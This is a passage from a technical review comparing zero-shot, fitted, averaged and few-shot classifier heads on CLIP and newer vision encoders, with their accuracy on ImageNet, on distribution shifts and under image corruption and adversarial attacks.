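mean of maxᵢ softmax(f(x)/T)ᵢ = accuracy.

A model that is 80% accurate but 90% confident needs a higher temperature, which flattens its probabilities. The method then adds the two models' probabilities and picks the class with the largest sum. It needs no shifted images, and the experiments used only 500 held-out images to set the temperatures, fewer than one per ImageNet class.

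The sum of two sets of probabilities isn't a linear head. But Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that adds the temperature-scaled scores, and for two linear heads this gives W₀/T₀ + W₁/T₁. Up to a constant factor, that is an averaged head with

α = T₀ / (T₀ + T₁).

If the zero-shot head is well calibrated (T₀ = 1) and the fitted head is overconfident enough to need T₁ = 2, the rule gives α = 1/3. This sets the mixing weight by calibration on ImageNet data alone, without using the criterion that pushes α towards the fitted head.

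Across 14 datasets, including text and satellite data as well as photographs, calibrated ensembles average 74.7% accuracy under shift, compared with 73.1% for uncalibrated ensembles and 72.1% for ensembles with weights tuned on the training distribution. The three methods differ much less in accuracy on the training distribution. Few of these comparisons involve two heads on one frozen encoder, where calibration might matter less. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of CLIP's two heads works about as well as averaging their weights.

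Kumar and colleagues prove that adding calibrated scores is the best way to combine two models on the training distribution, if the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the class. Two heads that use the same image vector are unlikely to meet the second condition. If CLIP's encoder gives a wolf a vector typical of a husky, both heads will misclassify it, and adding their scores counts the same evidence twice.

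Their analysis predicts that the ensemble will be at least as accurate as either model if the fitted model's extra cues weaken or disappear in the shifted data. If those cues reverse and point to the wrong class, the ensemble's accuracy lies between the two. Consistent with this, the ensemble did worse than the robust model alone on Waterbirds and two text datasets built with reversed cues. The averaged CLIP head improved on all five shifted sets, which suggests that ImageNet's cues are weak rather than reversed for most images in those sets.

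*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to three classifiers. It averages the probabilities of a zero-shot CLIP head, a linear probe on the frozen CLIP encoder and a separate network trained on the labelled images, with equal weights and no added tuning parameters. The method is designed mainly to flag images from classes that were absent in training, but also to classify accurately under shift. The separate network requires more compute than an averaged head, but it can use information that CLIP's features don't contain. Wortsman and colleagues also combined CLIP with a separate network, by averaging the scores of zero-shot CLIP and Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. Their ensemble reached 87.4% on ImageNet and 78.8% on the five shifts.

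### Heads that start from text or stay near it

An averaged head returns towards the text embeddings after training. Other methods try to keep the head close to them while it trains.

The simplest change is to start from W₀ instead of random weights and keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, start from the text embeddings, keep CLIP's scale fixed, and rescale every class vector to length one after each update. Rescaling confines the vectors to a sphere, which makes the problem non-convex, so the starting point can affect the final result. Rescaling also stops the weights from growing, so a head trained this way should be on the right scale for averaging with W₀.

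A penalty on movement gives a more direct constraint. Wortsman and colleagues minimised

cross-entropy + λ‖W − W₀‖²

over a wide range of λ. An approximation shows how the result differs from an averaged head. Suppose that, near the fitted solution, the training loss for one direction of the weights is ½h(w − w₁)², where h measures how strongly the images constrain that direction. With a penalty of ½λ(w − w₀)², the minimum is

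w = (hw₁ + λw₀) / (h + λ),

which is an average of the two weights with α = h/(h + λ). Each direction therefore gets its own α. With λ = 1, a direction with h = 9 keeps 90% of the change made by fitting, and one with h = 0.1 keeps about 9%.

The penalty should work well against noise, because it cancels most changes that the images barely support, but less well against misleading cues. If otters usually appear near water in a training set with a thousand photographs per class, h is large and the penalty barely reduces the head's reliance on water. An averaged head with α = 0.5 halves that reliance along with every other change. Noise probably matters more at 16 shots and misleading cues at full data, so the penalty seems better suited to few-shot heads.

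Wortsman and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains the head to match the zero-shot head's predictions as well as the labels:

(1 − α) · cross-entropy with the label + α · cross-entropy with the zero-shot probabilities.

This amounts to training on softened labels. If the zero-shot head assigns 70% to "terrier" and 20% to "spaniel" for a photograph of a terrier, the targets at α = 0.5 are 85% and 10%. However, distillation can preserve the zero-shot head's behaviour only on the training images, and ImageNet contains few sketches.

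In their full-data comparison, the penalised heads were usually slightly worse than the distilled ones. The averaged head matched or beat every alternative, including heads initialised from text, and required no training beyond that of the fitted head.

For few-shot training, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues give each class its own penalty in a method called CLAP (CLass-Adaptive linear Probe):

cross-entropy + Σ_c λ_c‖w_c − t_c‖²,

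where w_c is the trained vector for class c and t_c is its text embedding. They argue that one λ for all classes holds back those that are hard to learn, which may need to move further from their text embeddings. Choosing 1,000 penalties by hand would be impractical, so CLAP adapts a standard method for constrained optimisation, the augmented Lagrangian, and learns them from the training images. It updates the penalties only once, to avoid overfitting to those images.

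### Text as an extra training example

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodality Helps Unimodality*, use the text embeddings as data instead of as weights to stay close to. Since CLIP maps images and sentences into one space, a sentence naming a class can serve as another labelled example of it. Their cross-modal probe minimises

½ · (mean cross-entropy on images + mean cross-entropy on text embeddings).

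With 16 images and one sentence per class, the sentence is one of 17 examples but accounts for half of the loss, and adding more images doesn't reduce that share.

Lin and colleagues relate this to averaged heads through the representer theorem, according to which each class vector of an optimally trained linear head is a weighted sum of its training examples:

w_c = Σᵢ aᵢ_c · image vectorᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ_c · text vectorⱼ.

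An averaged head has the same form, but training sets its image coefficients without regard to the text, and a single α then sets the balance between image and text for all classes. Training the cross-modal probe sets all the coefficients together, so in principle a class with a misleading name could rely more on its images.

The text loss constrains the probe less tightly than a penalty on movement does, because many heads far from W₀ could also classify the 1,000 sentences correctly. Lin and colleagues observe that image and text vectors occupy slightly different parts of the space, so a head might satisfy the text loss using directions that matter little for images. In that case, the text would do little to protect accuracy on sketches.

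The main experiments use 11 ordinary datasets and a ResNet-50 encoder. Training on one image and one sentence per class gave better accuracy than most earlier methods achieved with two images. Text helps most when labels are scarce. With one image per class, mean accuracy is 36.7% for an ordinary linear probe and 59.1% for an averaged head, while with 16 images the scores are 71.1% and 71.6%. But these test images come from the same datasets as the training images. On ImageNet's shifted test sets, averaging still helps when the head has been trained on more than a thousand images per class.

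### Feature adapters

A feature adapter is a small trainable module that acts on the frozen encoder's output. CLIP-Adapter adds a two-layer network's output to the image vector v and keeps the text embeddings as class vectors. Ignoring the common scale, the score for class c is

t_c · v + α t_c · a(v),

where a is the trained network. Tip-Adapter instead stores the vectors of the labelled images and adds a term that grows with the test image's similarity to the stored images of class c:

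t_c · v + α · (weighted similarity to stored images of class c).

In both cases, the score is the zero-shot score plus a correction learned from labelled images, so α has much the same role as in an averaged head, though the correction needn't be linear in v. Tip-Adapter might do well under shift, because a sketch that resembles none of the stored photographs should get only a small correction, so its score would still depend mostly on the text embeddings.

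Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, however, found that existing few-shot methods typically did worse than zero-shot predictions under shift, sometimes dramatically. They attribute this to overfitting on the few labelled images and to settings tuned separately for each dataset. When they applied settings chosen for one dataset to another, accuracy fell by as much as 21% relative to their linear probe initialized from text.

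Lin and colleagues also say that some earlier work, including Tip-Adapter, "apparently" chose those settings using the large test set. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues say the same of CLIP-Adapter, but they cite earlier evidence and seem to be relying on Lin and colleagues, so the two reports may not be independent. If the claim is correct, the published few-shot accuracies of these adapters are somewhat too high. For someone with 16 labelled images per class and no test labels, the sensitivity to settings is the larger problem.

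The other methods need less information to set up:

| Method | What must be chosen | Data used to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged head, α = 0.5 | nothing after fitting | none |
| Averaged head, "optimal" α | mixing weight | the test results themselves |
| Calibrated ensemble | two temperatures | held-out images from the training distribution |
| Cross-modal probe | learning rate, weight decay, stopping time | up to four held-out images per class |
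| CLAP | one penalty per class | training images only |

For the results they label "optimal", Wortsman and colleagues choose the best α separately for each column, so these results show what is possible rather than what a user should expect. For linear heads, choosing α this way makes little difference to the shifted mean.

### Trained heads on one encoder

The broadest comparison on the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet is for ViT-B/16. Each averaged head in the table weights its two parent heads equally, and the last column uses the illustrative trend.

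| Head | Images per class | ImageNet | Mean of four shifts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt ensemble (Wortsman and colleagues) | 0 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 20.1 |
| Linear probe (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 65.9 | 46.3 | 9.5 |
| CoOp (Zhou and colleagues) | 16 | 71.7 | 59.4 | 16.1 |
| KgCoOp (Yao and colleagues) | 16 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 17.4 |
| Averaged head (Wortsman and colleagues) | 16 | 73.0 | 60.4 | 15.5 |
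| Fitted head (Wortsman and colleagues) | about 1,280 | 79.9 | 58.5 | 4.0 |
| Averaged head (Wortsman and colleagues) | about 1,280 | 78.2 | 62.4 | 10.4 |

None of the trained heads has more effective robustness than the prompt ensemble. KgCoOp loses the least, but of the heads that improve on ImageNet, it also gains the least. The 16-shot averaged head scores 0.3 points higher than KgCoOp under shift, a difference too small to rank them when the results come from different papers.

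Extra labels help the averaged head less than the fitted head, which is much less accurate with 16 images per class. Going from 16 images per class to the full training set raises the averaged head's accuracy by 5.2 points on ImageNet and 2.0 under shift, and the fitted head's by about 14 and 12. The full-data averaged head has the highest accuracy under shift in the table. It beats the prompt ensemble by 2.8 points under shift and by nearly ten on ImageNet.

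One check that doesn't depend on the trend is to replace some of each head's predictions with random guesses until its ImageNet accuracy matches the prompt ensemble's. The full-data averaged head would then score 54.6% under shift, 5.0 points below the ensemble, and the fitted head would be 9.5 points below. By this measure, averaging recovers almost half of the robustness lost in fitting, but it lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.7 points.

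## Does the pattern hold for newer encoders and for tasks unlike ImageNet?

Most of the comparisons so far use OpenAI's original CLIP encoders. With leading encoders from 2025, fitting a head to ImageNet still raises accuracy there and lowers it on most shifted test sets, but the ImageNet gain is about half as large as with the original encoders and the loss under shift is larger. On tasks where class names give the text encoder little information about the images, the zero-shot head can be so inaccurate that its robustness has no practical value.

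### Two image–text encoders from 2025

Like CLIP, Google DeepMind's SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder learn to match images with text. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP's choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image–text pair matches, and adds captioning and image-only objectives. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps CLIP's objective but trains the encoder on 5.4 billion image–text pairs and then on 22 million captioned videos.

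Bolya and colleagues list zero-shot accuracies for the largest version of each encoder. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, fitted linear probes to ImageNet on the same two encoders, so the two papers together give both heads:

| Test set | Perception Encoder, zero-shot | Perception Encoder, fitted | Change | SigLIP 2, zero-shot | SigLIP 2, fitted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
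| ImageNet | 85.4 | 89.3 | +3.9 | 85.0 | 89.1 | +4.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 80.2 | 81.6 | +1.4 | 79.8 | 81.6 | +1.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.5 | 92.2 | −4.3 | 96.6 | 92.2 | −4.4 |
| ObjectNet | 88.2 | 80.2 | −8.0 | 88.0 | 78.6 | −9.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 76.5 | 71.9 | −4.6 | 77.4 | 71.8 | −5.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6 | 89.0 | −3.6 | 90.5 | 84.6 | −5.9 |
| Mean of the five shifted sets | 86.8 | 83.0 | −3.8 | 86.5 | 81.8 | −4.7 |

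The differences have the same signs as for CLIP in 2021, but the two papers' protocols could account for part of the probes' losses. The probes would look worse than they are if they had to choose among all 1,000 classes on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet while the zero-shot heads chose among fewer. ImageNet-Sketch contains all 1,000 classes, so it avoids this problem, and the loss there is still about twice the 2.2 to 2.8 points measured with CLIP.

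Image size doesn't explain the losses either. Both Perception Encoder heads use images 448 pixels wide. The SigLIP 2 probe uses 512-pixel images and the zero-shot head uses 384-pixel ones. But Tschannen and colleagues report that a smaller version, L/16, scores 84.6% zero-shot on ObjectNet at 512 pixels, compared with 75.0% for the probe.

For a third encoder, EVA-CLIP 18B, mean accuracy over the five shifts falls by 7.7 points, from 84.1% with the zero-shot classifier to 76.4% with a probe. That probe uses 448-pixel images and reaches 87.9% on ImageNet, below the 88.9% that Bolya and colleagues list for a probe at 224 pixels. The larger images may not suit this encoder, so I would treat the 7.7-point drop as an overestimate.

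Bolya and colleagues also used zero-shot accuracy on these test sets to develop their training recipe. Raising the image size at the end of training, for instance, added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 points on the average across ImageNet and the five shifted sets. Choosing a recipe this way may favour text heads over fitted ones.

### Has the gap between the heads shrunk?

Whether the pattern holds depends on the measure. The table compares the new encoders with CLIP's results in the replication by Wortsman and colleagues. The fall in effective robustness is calculated using the illustrative trend. The last column comes from the random-guessing comparison, which needs no trend.

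| Encoder | ImageNet gain from fitting | Change in shifted mean | Fall in effective robustness | Zero-shot lead under shift at equal ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | +8.6 | −0.8 | 14.6 | 8.1 |
| Perception Encoder G | +3.9 | −3.8 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| SigLIP 2 g | +4.1 | −4.7 | 12.8 | 8.5 |

The gap on ImageNet has halved, partly because the zero-shot heads have less room to improve. Better encoders have raised both heads' scores under shift, but at equal ImageNet accuracy the zero-shot head still leads by about as much as it did in 2021.

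Labelling conventions seem to explain part of the remaining ImageNet gain. ReaL is a relabelling of ImageNet's validation images that accepts any of several correct classes. Fitting a head to the largest SigLIP 2 encoder adds 4.1 points when scored against the original labels, but only 2.0 against ReaL's, from 88.5% to 90.5%. Errors fall by 27% with the original labels and 17% with ReaL's, so the gain isn't smaller only because there were fewer errors left to fix.

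With SigLIP 2, the loss on ImageNet-R falls as encoder size increases, from 11.1 points for B to 6.5 for L and 4.4 for g, although the zero-shot head for B used much smaller images than the probe. On ObjectNet, the losses are 10.9, 9.6 and 9.4 points, so a larger encoder helps little.

Few-shot heads also remain less accurate than zero-shot text heads on ImageNet. At 256 pixels, a SigLIP 2 few-shot head given ten labelled images per class trails the zero-shot head by 6.0 points with the B/16 encoder, 3.7 with L/16 and 2.4 with g/16.

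### Encoders trained without captions

DINOv3, another Meta encoder, learns from images alone. A "student" network learns to match the output of a slowly changing "teacher" network on different crops of the same image. Its training images come mostly from the web but include ImageNet's, without their labels. A linear head fitted to ImageNet on DINOv3 does almost as well under shift as one on Perception Encoder. All heads in the next table are fitted, and the last column uses the illustrative trend.

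| Encoder | Pre-training | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | images and text | 85.2 | 72.6 | 9.2 |
| Franca g | images only | 84.8 | 60.7 | −2.0 |
| Web-DINO 7B | images only | 85.9 | 71.6 | 6.9 |
| DINOv2 g | images only | 87.3 | 74.8 | 7.4 |
| DINOv3 7B | images only | 88.4 | 81.9 | 12.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g | images and text | 89.1 | 81.8 | 10.6 |
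| Perception Encoder G | images and text | 89.3 | 83.0 | 11.4 |

Fitting a head to ImageNet evidently doesn't limit accuracy under shift to a fixed level. The encoders' accuracies span 4.5 points on ImageNet and 22.3 points under shift. DINOv3's fitted head is also 8.5 points more accurate under shift than CLIP's 2021 zero-shot head. For raw accuracy, a better encoder can matter more than the choice of head.

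The models in this table differ in size and training data as well as method. Siméoni and colleagues also compared two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network. They trained one to imitate DINOv3, and the other was trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k. With 256-pixel images, the DINOv3 version scores 88.9% on ReaL and the label-trained version 89.6%. On ImageNet-R, the two score 81.3% and 58.4% respectively.

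A text head still does better than a fitted one when the text encoder is trained after the image encoder. Siméoni and colleagues trained a text encoder to match the outputs of their ViT-L version of DINOv3. The resulting zero-shot head scores 93.0% on ImageNet-R and 80.5% on ObjectNet, against 88.1% and 74.8% for the head fitted on ImageNet. However, the two heads have different inputs, since only the text head uses the vectors for individual image patches.

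Google's ViT-22B, an image encoder trained on labelled JFT images, gives a similar result. LiT-22B keeps this encoder frozen and adds a text encoder. Replacing its zero-shot text classifier with a trained head raises accuracy from 85.9% to 89.5% on ImageNet and from 80.9% to 83.2% on ImageNetV2, but lowers it by 1.7 points on ImageNet-R, 6.3 on ImageNet-A and 13.3 on ObjectNet. As with the smaller JFT encoder, the robustness difference doesn't depend on training the image encoder with captions.

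### Classes that text describes poorly

Many captions contain names such as "terrier" and "teapot", but the name of an aircraft variant may give the text encoder little information about how the aircraft looks. The next table compares Perception Encoder's zero-shot head with a linear head trained on each dataset's training images. The test sets have no distribution shift.

| Dataset | Zero-shot head | Fitted head | Change |
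|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 96.9 | 97.8 | +0.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 96.9 | 98.7 | +1.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 94.7 | 96.5 | +1.8 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 78.5 | 85.2 | +6.7 |
| Oxford Flowers | 91.4 | 99.5 | +8.1 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 78.2 | 92.0 | +13.8 |

The gap is larger still for plant and animal species. On the 2017 version of iNaturalist, Perception Encoder's zero-shot head scores 41.1%. On the 2021 version, a fitted head on the same encoder scores 87.0%, and one on DINOv3 scores 89.8%. The two versions have different classes and images, but that is unlikely to explain most of Perception Encoder's 46-point gap.

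In such cases effective robustness can be misleading. Wortsman and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP scored under 30% on two tasks from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. The tasks are classifying wildlife photographs from new camera traps and satellite images from new times and regions. Suppose a zero-shot head scores 28% on both familiar and shifted images, while a fitted head scores 75% and 50%. On the illustrative trend, the zero-shot head has 17.5 points of effective robustness and the fitted head only 2.5, even though the fitted head is right almost twice as often on the shifted images.

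Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested what happens when labels are scarce as well. Besides ImageNet, they used two WILDS datasets:

- iWildCam has camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species, and the test photographs come from cameras absent from training. Their training subsets contained 1,370, 12,973 and 25,931 images.
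- Camelyon has small microscope images of tissue with or without a tumour, and the test images come from a different hospital. Their subsets contained 1,500, 7,500 and 15,000 images per class.

On ImageNet and its shifts, CLIP was more robust than encoders pre-trained on ImageNet, as in earlier work. With few labels on the other two datasets, the order reversed. A ViT-B/16 trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with DINO, the forerunner of DINOv3, outperformed CLIP's ViT-B/16 on both familiar and shifted images, whether CLIP used its zero-shot head or learned from the labelled images. The DINO model also outperformed a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k with labels.

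These results compare encoders together with their classifiers, so they don't isolate the head's effect, but they show that CLIP's advantage on ImageNet's shifts poorly predicts its advantage on other tasks. Effective robustness is also harder to interpret on Camelyon, because the evidence Singh and colleagues cite conflicts on whether accuracy there follows a baseline trend.

Weight averaging worked in more settings than the other methods tested. On iWildCam, averaging the weights of zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned version was the only method that significantly improved CLIP's robustness with both few and many labels. On Camelyon, the other methods often helped with the full training set but failed with one or more of the smaller subsets. This averaging covered whole networks, not only heads, so it might help less when the encoder is frozen.

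Task labels can also improve a text head without replacing it, as CoOp's gains on DOSCO-2k showed. CoOp is a reasonable choice when the class names are informative but the standard prompts don't suit the images. I expect it to help less when the class names are uninformative.

### Blur, noise and deliberate attacks

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture on seven natural shifts, three synthetic shifts and 11 kinds of attack. CLIP had higher effective robustness on the natural shifts but did worse on the synthetic shifts and attacks, by 11.8% on average.

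They also tested CLIP-Auto, a zero-shot head whose prompts come from an automatic search. Each prompt combines the class name with several "trigger" tokens, which are words or word fragments. At each step, the search uses gradients to propose replacements for one token and keeps the replacement with the lowest classification loss. Several of these prompts form an ensemble. Unlike CoOp, which can use any vectors, CLIP-Auto can only use tokens from the text encoder's vocabulary.

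With ViT-B/16, CLIP-Auto raises ImageNet accuracy from 66.9% to 69.5%, but the mean over the five shifted sets falls from 58.3% to 58.2%. Across six encoders, it gains between 0.1 and 2.6 points on ImageNet, and its shifted mean changes by no more than half a point either way. ImageNet-R accuracy falls with all six. Restricting learned prompts to real tokens therefore doesn't prevent the loss of effective robustness. (The ViT-B/16 baseline is about 1.4 points below other published scores for the 80-template ensemble, so the ImageNet gain may be overstated.)

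An adversarial attack changes an image slightly in order to cause an error. Here each colour value can change by at most 8 out of 255. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three ViT-B/16 models:

| Images | Standard ImageNet model | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.2 | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| Attack using the model's own gradients (FGSM) | 16.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Same attack, computed on another model | 78.9 | 62.7 | 64.1 |
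| Attack using only the model's outputs (NES) | 75.5 | 42.8 | 40.3 |

Part of CLIP's deficit is simply its lower accuracy on unaltered images. When the attack comes from another model, CLIP loses about four points and the standard model about five. CLIP is clearly more vulnerable to the attack that uses only its outputs, where it loses 24 points and the standard model nine. (The attacks used a random 1,000 validation images, so a difference of one or two points means little.)

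CLIP also has a weakness because it reads text in images. Wang, Jia and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet photograph, for example "boathouse" on a picture of a bald eagle. Such attacks caused an average drop of 34.7% for CLIP, and standard models were much less vulnerable.

None of these comparisons shows whether a fitted head on CLIP would resist altered images better. If an edit moves the image vector g(x) by δ, class i's lead over class j changes by

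(wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀδ.

An ordinary edit such as blur produces the same δ for both heads, so the difference between them depends on how strongly each head's class vectors respond to it. But an attacker can choose a different δ for each head. Repeating both tests with a probe fitted to the same CLIP encoder would settle the question.

In either case, it matters how far the image's vector moves when the image changes. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured this movement for six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders under nine common edits, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They used the radius of the smallest ball containing the vectors of all edited versions of an image. Average classification accuracy was roughly linear in this radius, and vision transformers moved less than ResNets of similar size. Simulated glass blur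 lowered a zero-shot ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4%.

The newer probes also suggest that robustness to corruption depends on the encoder. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, the trained head has an error score of 19.6 on DINOv3, 22.7 on Perception Encoder and 30.0 on SigLIP 2. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 score almost the same on sketches and renditions, so their results on these natural shifts would not have predicted the gap between them on ImageNet-C.

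### Which head should a practitioner use?

For someone choosing a classifier, accuracy on the expected images matters more than effective robustness. Suppose a share q of those images resembles the shifted sets and the rest resembles ImageNet. If fitting a head gains G points on ImageNet and loses L under shift, the fitted head is more accurate overall when

q < G / (G + L).

With CLIP's ViT-L/14@336px, the threshold is 8.6 / (8.6 + 0.8), or about 91%, so the fitted head is better unless nearly all the images are shifted. The threshold is about 51% with Perception Encoder and about 47% with SigLIP 2. These values assume an equal mixture of the five shifts. If the shifted images resemble ImageNetV2, the fitted head is better at any q.

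A zero-shot head with a prompt ensemble is therefore a good default for familiar, well-named objects in varied styles, especially on a recent encoder. When labels are plentiful but the mix of images is uncertain, the averaged head is worth trying first, because with CLIP it beat both the zero-shot and fitted heads under shift. Wortsman and colleagues tested it on older encoders, where the zero-shot head was further behind the fitted head on ImageNet, so a newer encoder may need a smaller share of the fitted weights.

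For ImageNet-like objects with 16 or fewer labelled images per class, a learned prompt or an averaged head is a better choice than an ordinary linear probe.

A fitted head makes more sense than a zero-shot head for rare species, aircraft variants, tissue samples and other classes whose appearance is hard to infer from their names. DINO's results on iWildCam and Camelyon suggest that an image-only encoder is also worth trying in these cases. About 200 labelled images are enough for a first check of the zero-shot head. The standard error of its accuracy would be at most 3.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 30% accuracy from 75%.

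These results give no reason to prefer either head for handling image corruption or deliberate attacks. Someone mainly concerned with those should compare encoders on the alterations they expect, and check separately whether text in the image can change the prediction.
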